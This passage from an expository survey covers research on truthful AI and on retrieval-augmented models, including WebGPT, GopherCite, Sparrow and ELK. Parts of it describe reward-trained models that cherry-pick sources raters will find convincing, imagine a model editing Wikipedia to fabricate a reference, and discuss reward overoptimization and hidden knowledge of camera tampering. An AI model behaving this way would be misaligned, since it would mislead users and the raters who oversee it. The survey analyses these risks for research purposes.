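In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues worried more about later systems that choose their statements to achieve a goal than about the errors of GPT-3, which most people knew not to trust. Such a system could tell persuasive falsehoods to millions of people, even if nobody intended it to. For example, a model trained to write headlines that attract clicks will probably learn to write false ones if those attract more clicks.

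They distinguished truthfulness from honesty. For every statement S,

truthful: if the system states S, then S is true;

honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.

Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness to honesty as a standard because it is unclear what a language model believes, or whether it believes anything. They also pointed out that training a system to be honest while rewarding it for stating a convenient falsehood could lead it to believe the falsehood.

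Because no system can avoid every false statement, "Truthful AI" proposed a ban on "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. In one version of the test, evaluators with access to all known information give a statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1, and a set of benchmark AI systems does the same. The statement is negligent if both scores fall below a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.3, a sales chatbot might claim that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light when it blocks only one type. If the evaluators give this claim 0.05, it is negligent if the benchmark systems give it 0.1, but not if they give it 0.8 because the evidence against it came out later.

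This standard covers information that a system could easily have obtained, so a chatbot with a search engine would be responsible for facts it could have looked up. But repeating a source's error would not be negligent if the chatbot had good reason to trust the source. On disputed questions, such as whether minimum wages reduce employment, a system could report surveys of economists and summarise the arguments, much as a knowledgeable journalist would.

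Evans and colleagues suggested retrieval as one way to build truthful AI systems. Retrieval shifts much of the work to creating reliable sources, which they thought might be a helpful way to divide the problem. They also expected AI systems to eventually write most of the text on the web, which could make reliable text harder to identify.

### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested how often language models repeat popular misconceptions. They wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories. They tested an initial set on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model.

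An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" is truthful. Lin and colleagues therefore also judged whether each answer was informative. The table gives percentages of answers, with the last column calculated from their results.

| Who answered | Truthful | Truthful and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0 | 14.2 | 58.5 |
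| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 19.3 | 67.0 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 19.3 | 76.2 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4 | 18.2 | 79.4 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, prompted to be truthful | 58.1 | 21.4 | 41.9 |
| A person with internet access | 94 | 87 | 6 |

Larger models were less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Small models scored better partly because they often gave no real answer. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose slightly with size, but the share that were informative and false rose much more, and those are the answers most likely to mislead someone. Larger models also tended to do worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, where they had to pick an answer.

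Lin and colleagues had selected some questions because the largest GPT-3 got them wrong, which lowered its score but explains only part of the result. On the 380 questions they had not tested beforehand, the largest model still scored below the smallest, and the separate GPT-Neo/J models showed a similar trend on the full set. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the form of the questions probably did not cause the result.

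TruthfulQA attributed many of the models' errors to imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that are likely in the training text. If 70 of every 100 texts about smashing a mirror mention bad luck, a model that predicts text perfectly will give bad luck a probability of 70 percent, and more training on the same text will not change this. Non-imitative falsehoods come from a failure to learn. For example, GPT-3 gave the product of 1,241 and 123 as 14,812, but the correct answer is 152,643. Most hallucinations are also non-imitative, and better training should make them rarer.

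Later models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI reversed this trend, improving slowly with size on the multiple-choice version. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if prompted to answer honestly, and without this training the model also got worse with size. This result fits Lin and colleagues' view that changing what models are trained to do would help more than making them larger.

Retrieval helps with non-imitative falsehoods by supplying a fact that the model would otherwise guess, and Facebook's chatbot experiments had already shown a large drop in hallucination. It is less certain to help with imitative falsehoods, because the system can still retrieve the web pages from which the model learned that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, so it also has to prefer reliable pages. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues described a version of GPT-3 that searches the web and quotes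 what it finds. It was truthful on 75 percent of TruthfulQA's questions. They credited its preference for reliable sources to filtering by the search engine Bing and to their own instructions to raters. The model answered the mirror question sensibly, warning that you might cut yourself, but it also claimed that people can make a wish come true "by the power of thought".

### Judging support instead of truth

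The alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes had suggested the WebGPT project. Its central idea was that people can judge whether sources support a claim more easily than whether the claim is true. One example in the paper is a question about training crows to bring gifts. Suppose an answer states that crows and their relatives are the only animals known to give gifts to humans. To check this, a rater would have to research animal behaviour. If the answer includes a quotation from a birdwatching site that makes the same claim, the rater only has to compare two sentences.

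Nakano and colleagues expected ratings to be more accurate and less noisy when raters compare claims with sources, because clear instructions are easier to write for that task. Raters should then agree more often, and developers should need fewer ratings.

The crow example also shows that such a comparison does not establish whether the source is right. The quotation fully supports the claim, but cat owners may doubt it because cats sometimes leave dead mice on the doormat. Support is good evidence of truth only if the sources are reliable and give a fair picture of what is known.

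Nakano and colleagues warned that training on these ratings rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if they are unrepresentative. If 17 of 20 pages on a claim reject it and the model quotes only the three that support it, the rater sees no disagreement. Random mistakes by raters tend to cancel out over thousands of ratings, but a consistent weakness like this does not, and training can teach the model to exploit it. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of the problem in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions built into a question, and they expected it to get worse with more capable models.

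A capable model might even create its own evidence. Nakano and colleagues noted that if WebGPT had been able to fill in web forms, it could have edited Wikipedia to produce a reliable-looking reference, and training would probably have reinforced this behavior. They considered the risk very low because WebGPT could only send searches and follow links.

Someone also has to decide which sources are trustworthy. Nakano and colleagues decided this for their raters and did not expect everyone to agree with their choices.

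Citations may also make people too trusting. WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but its answers looked more authoritative, and people tend to rely too heavily on automated systems. Suppose a chatbot without citations gets 40 of 100 answers wrong, and users believe a quarter of its answers, right or wrong. A second chatbot cites sources and gets only 20 wrong, but users believe three quarters of its answers. They end up with 15 false beliefs instead of 10, but also 60 true ones instead of 15. Whether the second chatbot is better depends on how much harm the false beliefs do.

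### Having models argue both sides

Nakano and colleagues proposed debate as a remedy for selective evidence, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei had described in 2018. Models would learn to find evidence both for and against a claim, and a person would judge the result. If one side quoted only the three favourable pages, the other could win by quoting some of the remaining 17. This should help with cherry-picked claims like the one about US emissions, where an opponent would only have to point out the rise in 2018.

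Debate helps less when the available sources share an error, or when the judge cannot follow the arguments. Evans and colleagues compared a person judging a far more capable system to a hunter-gatherer evaluating the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. They thought debate might still help people supervise such systems, but presented it as an idea for research.

They also suggested asking the system follow-up questions, such as whether the user would change their mind after researching the topic for a day. A system that had left out important evidence would then have to admit it or tell a clearer falsehood. This requires the system to be fairly truthful already.

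### What the model itself knows

Even a perfect check of an answer against its sources would not reveal what else the model had learned. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described a more general version of this problem. Suppose a model predicts what security cameras will show after various actions, and people choose the action with the best-looking footage. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed happy people regardless of what was happening. The model might represent the tampering internally, because this helps it predict the footage, but people watching would not see it.

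Developers could train a "reporter" to read the model's internal state and answer questions about it, using cases where people know the right answers. But two very different reporters could do well in this training. A direct translator would report what the model's internal state represents, while a human simulator would predict and report what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers would differ only when the footage misled people, and in those cases people could not supply the right answers for training.

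The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a simple fix, which is to reward reporters whose answers change more when the model's internal state changes. A human simulator's answers need not change in this way. But a reporter could still earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any situation consistent with the footage.

The same reasoning applies to documents. Suppose a language model has learned that Tony Knowles is the governor of Alaska, but retrieves an old newspaper article that names Steve Cowper instead. If raters reward only answers that the article supports, the model does best by answering "Cowper", and raters would see no sign that it had learned otherwise. Training on support alone therefore encourages a model to give the answer a person would conclude from the documents, even if its parameters hold better information.

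A possible alternative is to look inside the model. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations could usually recover the right answer even when the output was wrong. This is encouraging, but the researchers had created the errors and knew the right answers, which developers will not always know. This method also cannot correct a model that has learned something false. Evans and colleagues made the same point about lie detectors for AI, which would test whether a model is being honest rather than whether its statements are true.

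### The search researchers' case

Metzler, Tay and colleagues at Google had proposed answers with references for a different reason. In *Rethinking Search* (2021), they argued that people want to consult an expert but have to settle for a search engine, which returns documents instead of an answer. Language models could write answers, but Metzler and colleagues called them "dilettantes" because they hallucinated and could not point to documents that supported their statements. They proposed combining language models with search methods to give expert-quality answers. Nakano and colleagues later credited them with suggesting that references could help people judge accuracy.

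Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, objected to both the technology and the goal. They argued that language models learn only which words go together and cannot reason, so expecting them to do arithmetic was a "category error". This argument has not held up well, since later models solve hard mathematical problems, but the paper's other objections do not depend on it.

One problem was that the proposed design did not guarantee a reliable link between the generated text and the source it cited. This applies less to WebGPT, which could only quote text that appeared on a page, though its answer could still misstate the quotation.

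Their case of a 24-hour advice nurse is harder to answer. In the United States, which nurse a person can call depends on their hospital or insurance plan. Many health providers write on their websites that "you" can call at any time, meaning their own patients. A chatbot might give one of these numbers and cite the right page. A rater might well approve the answer because the number is real and the page appears to support it, but the caller could still be turned away. According to the University of Washington, something like this happened to a friend of Bender's, who waited on hold for a long time to reach a nurse who could not help. Bender pointed out that a person might have asked for more information first, and that a list of links would have made the different plans easy to see.

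Shah and Bender also worried about questions with false assumptions. In 2021, Google responded to a search for the ugliest language in India by displaying a passage that named Kannada, which has about 40 million speakers. The passage supported the answer, but a good answer would have challenged the question. Nakano and colleagues found much the same weakness in WebGPT.

More broadly, Shah and Bender argued that people often search to learn what their options are. Someone facing eviction may find governments, charities and religious groups that offer help, but also predatory companies. A single answer that blends these sources hides the range of choices and makes it harder to judge who is behind each one. Presenting two sides instead can make a fringe view look as credible as a well-supported one. Debate has the same problem if users get no help weighing the arguments.

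They were less convincing when they called expert answers "a technologist's dream" that nobody had asked for. Lin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Musings About the Future of Search* that before writing was invented, people could get information only by asking someone who knew, but experts had little time, lived far away or had died. People therefore wanted to ask experts long before search engines existed, though this does not show that a language model is a good substitute for an expert.

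Shah and Bender accepted that conversational systems could be useful for simple lookups, and expected companies to build them anyway. They asked developers to be open about the systems' limits, the texts behind them and the commercial interests that shape their results. For other kinds of search, they wanted tools that put the sources first and helped people compare them.

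## Learning to browse and cite from human feedback

In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind trained three systems to answer with sources, using people's ratings of the systems' answers. All three teams wanted more accurate answers, and OpenAI presented the first system, WebGPT, as a step towards "more truthful AI".

### WebGPT's browser

The builders of REALM and RAG had trained their own retrievers. Nakano and colleagues left retrieval to Bing and trained GPT-3 to use a text-only browser, much as a person would. At each step, the model receives a written summary of the situation and replies with one command. Given the question about training crows to bring gifts, it began as follows:

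1. It searched for "how to train crows to bring you gifts".
2. It clicked on a result from a birdwatching site.
3. It quoted a sentence about crows giving gifts to humans, and the browser saved this extract with the page's title and domain name.
4. It went back to the search results.

The next summary contained the question, the saved quotation, a list of these four actions, the text of the results page and the number of actions left, 96. The summary was the model's only memory, so the model kept only the quotation from the birdwatching page. It could now search again, open another link, scroll, look for a phrase on the page or quote something else. Any other text would have wasted an action.

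Browsing ends when the model gives the command to stop or reaches the limit on actions or quoted text. The model then receives the question and the quotations, and writes an answer with numbered references. It no longer has access to the pages, so it can't consult an important qualification that it didn't quote.

Most of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". To stop the model from copying existing answers, Nakano and colleagues removed links to Reddit and the question site Quora. They also blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or its reference answer.

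### Demonstrations and comparisons

GPT-3 could not use the browser's commands without training, so Nakano and colleagues first paid people to answer questions with the same browser. They collected 6,209 demonstrations, which took about 15 minutes each, and trained GPT-3 to predict the person's next command, a method called behaviour cloning. A model that only copies people is unlikely to do much better than they do, so the researchers also collected 21,548 comparisons between pairs of answers, mostly written by models.

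Each comparison took about ten minutes. The labeller rated how trustworthy each source was, marked how well the sources supported each claim, and decided which answer was more useful overall. A claim counted as supported if a reliable source backed it up or if it was common knowledge. Two labellers agreed 73 percent of the time, so the data were quite noisy.

Training used only the final choice between the two answers, so the model never learned directly from the labels on individual claims. That choice reflected coherence and usefulness as well as support. Nakano and colleagues tried adding some of the more detailed ratings, but this did not noticeably improve the results. Five of the 56 contractors provided about half of the data.

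### From comparisons to rewards

The comparisons served to train a reward model, which reads a question and an answer with its references and returns a number r. The difference between two answers' numbers gives the probability that a labeller will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted probability that the labeller prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73 percent. A two-point lead gives 88 percent, and equal scores give 50 percent. The loss for each comparison is −log of the probability the model gave the labeller's choice. If the labeller preferred A but the reward model scored it one point below B, that probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, so training raises A's score and lowers B's.

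Nakano and colleagues used the reward model in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, in which WebGPT browses, writes an answer and receives

reward = r(answer) − 0.02 · Σ log [ p_new(token) / p_clone(token) ].

The sum runs over everything the model wrote, and it grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the behaviour-cloned model. This penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the labellers' judgements. Without it, training may produce answers that score well but that people would dislike.

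The other way is best-of-n selection. The cloned model answers the same question n times, browsing from scratch each time, and the system keeps the answer with the highest reward. This involves no further training.

Selection worked better than reinforcement learning. Compared with a single answer from the cloned model, labellers preferred the best of 64 answers 68 percent of the time and the reinforcement learning model's answer 58 percent of the time. By the formula above, these are gains of about 0.75 and 0.32 points. Doubling the number of demonstrations added about 0.13 points, so if that trend had continued, matching the gain from selection would have taken more than 300,000 demonstrations.

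Nakano and colleagues suggested several reasons for this, though they did not test them separately. With 64 attempts, the system can visit many more websites and judge what it found with hindsight, whereas one bad search can spoil a single attempt. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from cloned and best-of-n models, so it was probably less reliable on the unfamiliar answers that reinforcement learning produced. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning. Combining the two methods helped little more, perhaps because both exploit the same reward model's mistakes and because reinforcement learning makes the 64 attempts more alike.

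Two of WebGPT's developers, Schulman and Hilton, later studied such mistakes more closely with Gao in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model in place of human raters and trained a second one on its judgements. They could then raise the answers' scores from the second model and measure how their scores from the first changed, without paying for new human ratings each time. Because the second model copies the first imperfectly, pushing its score too high can make the answers worse by the first model's standard.

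### How good were WebGPT's answers?

The best WebGPT model had 175 billion parameters and chose from 64 answers. Labellers preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 percent of the time, which suggests that it learned something from the comparisons that it would not have learned by copying alone. However, these labellers followed the same procedure used to produce the reward model's training data, so the system had in effect selected its answers to suit them. Its answers were only about as factually accurate as the demonstrators'.

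Raters also preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69 percent of the time. For this test, Nakano and colleagues removed the references and hired new raters, giving them only brief instructions. The system that Krishna and colleagues had built for the same dataset won only 23 percent of such comparisons, although it used much less computation. Nakano and colleagues considered this the less meaningful test, partly because many Reddit questions receive only a few low-effort answers.

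A smaller experiment measured how much browsing helped with plain facts. After training on 256 trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 58.7 percent on TriviaQA by itself and 69.5 percent when it was given WebGPT's answer first. On questions that did not overlap with TriviaQA's training data, its score rose from 39.0 to 52.4 percent. Both versions used the same underlying model, which is good evidence that browsing caused the gain.

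On TruthfulQA, 75 percent of WebGPT's answers were true, but only 54 percent were both true and informative. The first figure may be slightly too high because the researchers cut the answers to 50 tokens, which left about 3 percent of them empty, and empty answers counted as truthful.

One question WebGPT got wrong was "If you dream of doing something and make a wish, will you succeed?" It claimed that thinking can make a wish come true, which Nakano and colleagues give as an example of quoting from an unreliable source. GPT-3, prompted to be helpful, replied that it had no comment, which was better for the user than the false answer WebGPT found by searching. GPT-3 gave that reply to 49 percent of the questions, while WebGPT nearly always tried to answer.

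Nakano and colleagues thought such failures occurred because TruthfulQA's questions differ from those in ELI5, where nearly all the training questions came from. They proposed training on questions chosen to mislead the model. To see whether wording also mattered, they wrote three questions about each of 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, such as "When did the moon landing happen?" and "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" Questions that assumed the false belief seemed to get less accurate answers, but 60 questions were too few to be sure. Even so, the models rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and larger models rejected them more consistently.

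### GopherCite

DeepMind built GopherCite to make each claim quick to check. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes how Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, was trained to follow each answer with a page title and a quotation. GopherCite sends the user's question to Google unchanged and reads long extracts from the results. When GopherCite writes a quotation, the software allows only tokens that continue an exact passage from the source. This prevents the model from making up quotations, but it can still make up the answer.

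The answer comes first and the quotation second:

P(answer, quotation | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(quotation | answer, question, documents).

The model therefore writes its answer first and then finds a quotation for it. Menick and colleagues pointed out that the quotation is not guaranteed to be the reason the model gave that answer. Krishna and colleagues had exposed the same problem by swapping in random passages. With GopherCite, though, a reader can at least check whether the quotation supports the answer.

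Menick and colleagues had Gopher generate demonstrations instead of paying people to write them. They prompted it with a few examples, collected tens of thousands of answers with quotations, and asked contractors to pick out the good ones, which gave them about 5,000 training examples. They then trained a reward model on 33,242 comparisons and used it both to select answers and for reinforcement learning.

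Raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply, and whether it was supported, meaning the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. An answer could be one without the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that strawberries are the only fruit with seeds on the outside. The quotation supported this, but the answer didn't explain anything, so the raters marked it as supported but not plausible. When asked for the day the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, GopherCite gave a precise date in 1977 but quoted lines that contained no date, so the raters marked the answer as plausible but not supported.

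GopherCite could also abstain, replying "I don't know" when the reward for its best answer fell below an adjustable threshold. The table gives the approximate percentage of attempted answers that were both plausible and supported.

| | Natural Questions (115 questions) | ELI5 (121 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Answering every question | 80% | 67% |
| Answering 70 percent of questions | 90% | 80% |

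Abstaining has a cost that these percentages hide. On Natural Questions, GopherCite gave about 92 good answers and 23 bad ones when it answered everything. When it answered only 70 percent, it gave about 72 good answers and 8 bad ones, so it withheld 20 good answers to avoid 15 bad ones. The trade was better on ELI5, where it withheld about 13 good answers to avoid 23 bad ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a bad answer is than none, as it did for Watson on *Jeopardy!*

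The reference answers to the Natural Questions sample, with the paragraphs annotators chose as evidence, were plausible and supported 83.5 percent of the time. GopherCite's 90 percent is higher, but people might also have done better if they could skip the hardest third of the questions. The samples were small, so the margin of error was about six or seven points when GopherCite answered every question.

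### Supported but false

Menick and colleagues then tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA. When raters could see the quotations, they marked 59.3 percent of the answers as plausible and supported. When raters judged the same answers without the quotations, but with lists of correct and incorrect answers for comparison, they marked only 22.4 percent as true. At least 36.9 percent of the answers were therefore plausible and supported but false.

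GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters' comments suggested that they knew such answers were not literally true. Their instructions told them to reject answers they knew to be false, but their training had not covered advertising slogans or fiction.

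Clearer instructions would solve only part of the problem. Few people write that Red Bull does not make wings grow, so a system that must quote a source has almost nothing to quote for the true answer. The system did better when asked how much of the brain people use, because articles have debunked the idea that we use only 10 percent. Menick and colleagues gave "No US President was ever an AI researcher" as another true claim that is hard to support with a short quotation, since it would take a list of every president's occupations.

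GopherCite was less truthful than the original Gopher, which gave true answers to 31.0 percent of the questions. This was partly because GopherCite attempted more of them. The share of answers that were both true and informative barely changed, from 21.2 percent for Gopher to 22.2 percent for GopherCite. WebGPT scored much higher, at 54 percent. Different people judged the two systems, but their designs probably mattered too. WebGPT could keep searching, and its labellers rated the trustworthiness of sources and accepted common knowledge without a quotation. GopherCite accepted whatever pages Google returned.

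Menick and colleagues concluded that citing evidence is only one part of making a model trustworthy, because "not all claims supported by evidence are true". They did not think a list of approved sources would be enough, since even Wikipedia contains errors and no list could cover every subject.

### Sparrow

WebGPT and GopherCite answered single questions. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) extended GopherCite's methods to conversation and added 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. The resulting chatbot, Sparrow, was based on DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

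Sparrow treats a search as another turn in the conversation. It writes a query, and the software adds an extract of up to 500 characters from one of Google's results. Sparrow then writes its reply, and the user sees the extract beside it. GopherCite uses the reverse order, with the answer before the extract. Sparrow can use only one extract at a time, so it cannot combine several sources as WebGPT can.

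For each reply, Sparrow writes four candidates without searching. It also writes two queries, takes two results for each, and writes one candidate from each result. Two reward models then score all eight. The preference model predicts which reply people would like best, and the rule model estimates the probability p_i that the reply follows rule i:

score = [ e^R / (e^R + e^R̄) ] × (p_1 · p_2 · … · p_n)^(1/n),

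where R is the reply's preference score and R̄ is the average preference score. The system shows the candidate with the highest score, so this step also decides whether the user gets a reply with evidence. Sparrow and the raters agreed more than 90 percent of the time on whether a reply needed any.

The second factor averages over the rules, so breaking one rule lowers the score only modestly. Suppose there are 23 rules, and a reply is certain to follow 22 of them but has only a 10 percent chance of following the last. The second factor is then 0.1^(1/23), or 0.90. If people like this reply one point more than average, its score is 0.73 × 0.90 = 0.66, which is higher than the 0.50 of an average reply that follows every rule. The rule model also provided part of the reward in reinforcement learning, so Sparrow did not rely on this step alone.

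In DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), Glaese and colleagues asked people to trick Sparrow into breaking a particular rule. The participants succeeded in 8 percent of conversations, while the original model broke the rules roughly three times as often. But training did not reduce violations of some rules, including those against stereotypes and medical advice. One likely reason is that Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support medical advice or even a stereotype. Raters who had only compared replies might also have preferred a well-sourced answer without realising that it broke a rule.

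When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78 percent of the time. It gave evidence on 84 percent of the turns that needed it, so about two thirds of those turns received a plausible, supported answer. In GopherCite's test on ELI5 questions, the two systems did about equally well, with Sparrow at 54 percent and GopherCite at 59 percent.

The ratings for support did not require checking facts, but Glaese and colleagues also looked up the claims in 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with the original model without search. They judged 63 percent of Sparrow's replies to be fully true, compared with 44 percent for the original model, and about 80 percent of Sparrow's to be at least mostly true. The people who had held the conversations rated Sparrow as trustworthy 69 percent of the time and the original model 54 percent. It is mildly reassuring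 that the more accurate model was also trusted more, but the trust ratings covered whole conversations and do not show whether people noticed which replies were wrong.

Sparrow's developers described their goal as "correct" rather than "honest" answers, because their methods did not address what the model believed. They expected honesty to require other methods, such as interpretability and eliciting latent knowledge.

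### What later assistants inherited

The clearest evidence that this research influenced a product concerns ChatGPT. OpenAI's 2023 announcement *ChatGPT plugins* describes the chatbot's new web browsing feature as "motivated by past work" and names WebGPT, GopherCite, BlenderBot 2 and LaMDA. According to TechCrunch, the browsing plugin searched with Bing, showed which websites it had visited and cited its sources, so its visible behavior also resembled WebGPT's.

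It is less certain that ChatGPT's training drew on WebGPT's. OpenAI may well have reused WebGPT's demonstrations, comparisons or rules for judging sources, but neither a statement about motivation nor the use of reward models in later assistants establishes this. OpenAI had trained WebGPT with "the same general methods" as its earlier models, so later developers could have taken these methods from other work.

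Sparrow's influence is harder to trace. Many later chatbots also combine search with rules about what they may say, but their developers could have arrived at this combination independently, much as later researchers rediscovered methods from TREC. DeepMind did not release Sparrow as a product at the time. Geoffrey Irving, who helped develop it, described it as a proof of concept not ready to be deployed, according to VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*.

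## Retrieved text in the prompt of an unmodified model

OpenAI and DeepMind had to train very large models to build WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow, which few other organisations could afford. From 2022 onward, researchers showed that a finished language model could use retrieved text without any further training if a program simply put the text in its prompt. Here is a complete prompt of this kind, with invented passages:

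> Answer the question using only the passages below. If they do not contain the answer, reply that you don't know.
>
> Passage 1 (newspaper, March 1989): Governor Steve Cowper of Alaska spoke to reporters in Juneau on Tuesday.
>
> Passage 2 (newspaper, May 2001): Alaska's governor, Tony Knowles, returned from Washington yesterday.
>
> Question: Who was governor of Alaska in 2001?

The model treats all of this as one text and predicts what comes next. Each new token can depend on any earlier one, so having "2001" in both the question and the second passage's label makes "Tony Knowles" a likely continuation. The model's parameters don't change, so it keeps nothing from the passages for the next question. The instruction only makes some answers more probable than others. If the retriever had found only the 1989 passage, the model should have replied that it didn't know, but it might have answered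 "Cowper" from the passage or "Knowles" from its parameters.

### Google results in the prompt

In *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*, Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) added text from the web to the prompt of an unmodified 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher. They used few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt and relies on the model to continue the pattern. Each of their 15 examples had a paragraph of evidence, a question and an answer. The prompt ended with a paragraph from the web and the new question.

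Their system sent the question to Google unchanged and took the text of the top 20 pages. The pages averaged 2,056 words each, too long for Gopher's 2,048-token input limit, so the system split them into six-sentence paragraphs and kept the 50 that best matched the question by TF-IDF. Gopher read each paragraph separately and wrote four answers from it, for a total of 200 candidate answers.

The simplest way to choose among the answers is to take the one to which Gopher assigns the highest probability given the question and paragraph. But Gopher sometimes assigned high probabilities to wrong answers just because they appeared in the paragraph. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore also estimated how probable the question was, given the answer and paragraph. If a paragraph names Alaska's governor and one of its senators, either name is easy to copy, but "Who is the governor?" is a much likelier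 question when the answer is the governor's name. The score that worked best combined several such probabilities.

The table gives exact-match scores for Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the percentage of correct labels for FEVER. HotpotQA questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages.

| What Gopher received | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence, one answer | 21.7 | 20.7 | 44.5 |
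| One Google paragraph, one answer | 23.1 | 24.5 | 52.2 |
| No evidence, best of 200 answers | 25.8 | 21.2 | 44.5 |
| 50 Google paragraphs, most probable answer | 32.7 | 26.3 | 52.0 |
| 50 Google paragraphs, combined score | 38.4 | 30.3 | 57.2 |
| Annotators' evidence, best of 200 answers | 61.7 | 54.8 | 66.6 |

On Natural Questions, a single paragraph retrieved with Google added only 1.4 points. Most of the gain came from reading many paragraphs and choosing well among the answers. The 50 paragraphs contained the right answer for 85 percent of these questions, but the system often failed to pick it out. On HotpotQA, they contained the right answer for only 55.5 percent of questions, because one search often can't find both facts a question requires.

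A 7-billion-parameter version of the model, given five paragraphs from Google results, beat Gopher without search on Natural Questions. Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that "searching the Internet is worth more than 273 billion parameters". However, search did little for small models on tasks that required more reasoning.

The evidence that search could update a model's knowledge was weaker. Gopher's training data ended in November 2020, and on 80 questions about later facts, search raised its score from 15.8 to 22.4 percent, or about five more correct answers. Lazaridou and colleagues suspected that outdated facts in Gopher's parameters interfered with its use of the search results.

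### In-Context RALM and REPLUG

Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, applied the same idea to predicting ordinary text. Their method, In-Context RALM, puts one retrieved passage in front of the text so far:

p(x_1, …, x_n) = Π p(x_i | [R(x_<i); x_<i]),

where x_<i is the text before token i, R(x_<i) is the passage retrieved for it, and the square brackets join the two. In practice, the system ran a new BM25 search every four tokens, using the last 32 tokens as the query. RETRO had searched only every 64. Frequent searches improved the predictions but were expensive, because the model has to reprocess the text after each change of passage.

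A GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters reached a perplexity of 21.5 on WikiText-103 using text retrieved with BM25, slightly better than the 22.0 that a version more than twice its size reached without retrieval. The benefit was smaller for some stronger models. Retrieval lowered perplexity by 11 percent for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, but by only 3 percent for the 33-billion-parameter version.

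The method also improved question answering. With no worked examples in the prompt, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 12.0 on Natural Questions without retrieved passages and 31.0 with two passages found by DPR. DPR's own system, which used a reader trained for the task, had scored 41.5.

Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, used several passages without having to fit them all into one input. The model reads the text x once with each passage d in front of it, and REPLUG averages the predictions for the next token y:

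p(y|x) = Σ_d λ(d,x) p(y|d,x), with λ(d,x) = exp s(d,x) / Σ_d′ exp s(d′,x).

This is the same kind of average as in RAG-Token, but the language model stays frozen. The score s is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which lies between −1 and 1, so the weights are fairly even. For example, two passages with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 have weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

Shi and colleagues also trained the retriever using the frozen model's predictions. As in Atlas, each retrieved passage's target depends on the probability p(y|d,x) that the model gives to the text that actually came next:

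Q(d) = exp[p(y|d,x)/β] / Σ_d′ exp[p(y|d′,x)/β].

Training then updates only the retriever's parameters, moving its probabilities P(d) towards the targets Q(d) by minimising Σ_d P(d) log[P(d)/Q(d)]. With β = 0.1, the setting Shi and colleagues used, the London document's target in the Buckingham Palace example is over 0.99, compared with 0.84 under Atlas's rule.

The retriever, trained on the predictions of one GPT-3 model, also improved other models' predictions of ordinary text. Its effect on question answering was smaller. The table gives exact-match scores for OpenAI's Codex with 16 examples in its prompt.

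| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Codex without passages | 40.6 | 73.6 |
| Ten passages joined in one prompt | 44.2 | 76.0 |
| REPLUG, ten passages read separately | 44.7 | 76.8 |
| REPLUG with the trained retriever | 45.5 | 77.3 |

Joining the passages in one prompt provided most of the gain and needs one pass through the model instead of ten. It also works when an interface returns only text, while REPLUG needs the model's probabilities.

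### Alternating reasoning and search

Questions like those in HotpotQA often need a second search that depends on the result of the first. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), at Princeton and Google, introduced ReAct, a method that has the model write a short "thought" before each action. They gave Google's PaLM three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on the page, and finish with an answer. After each action, the software adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues.

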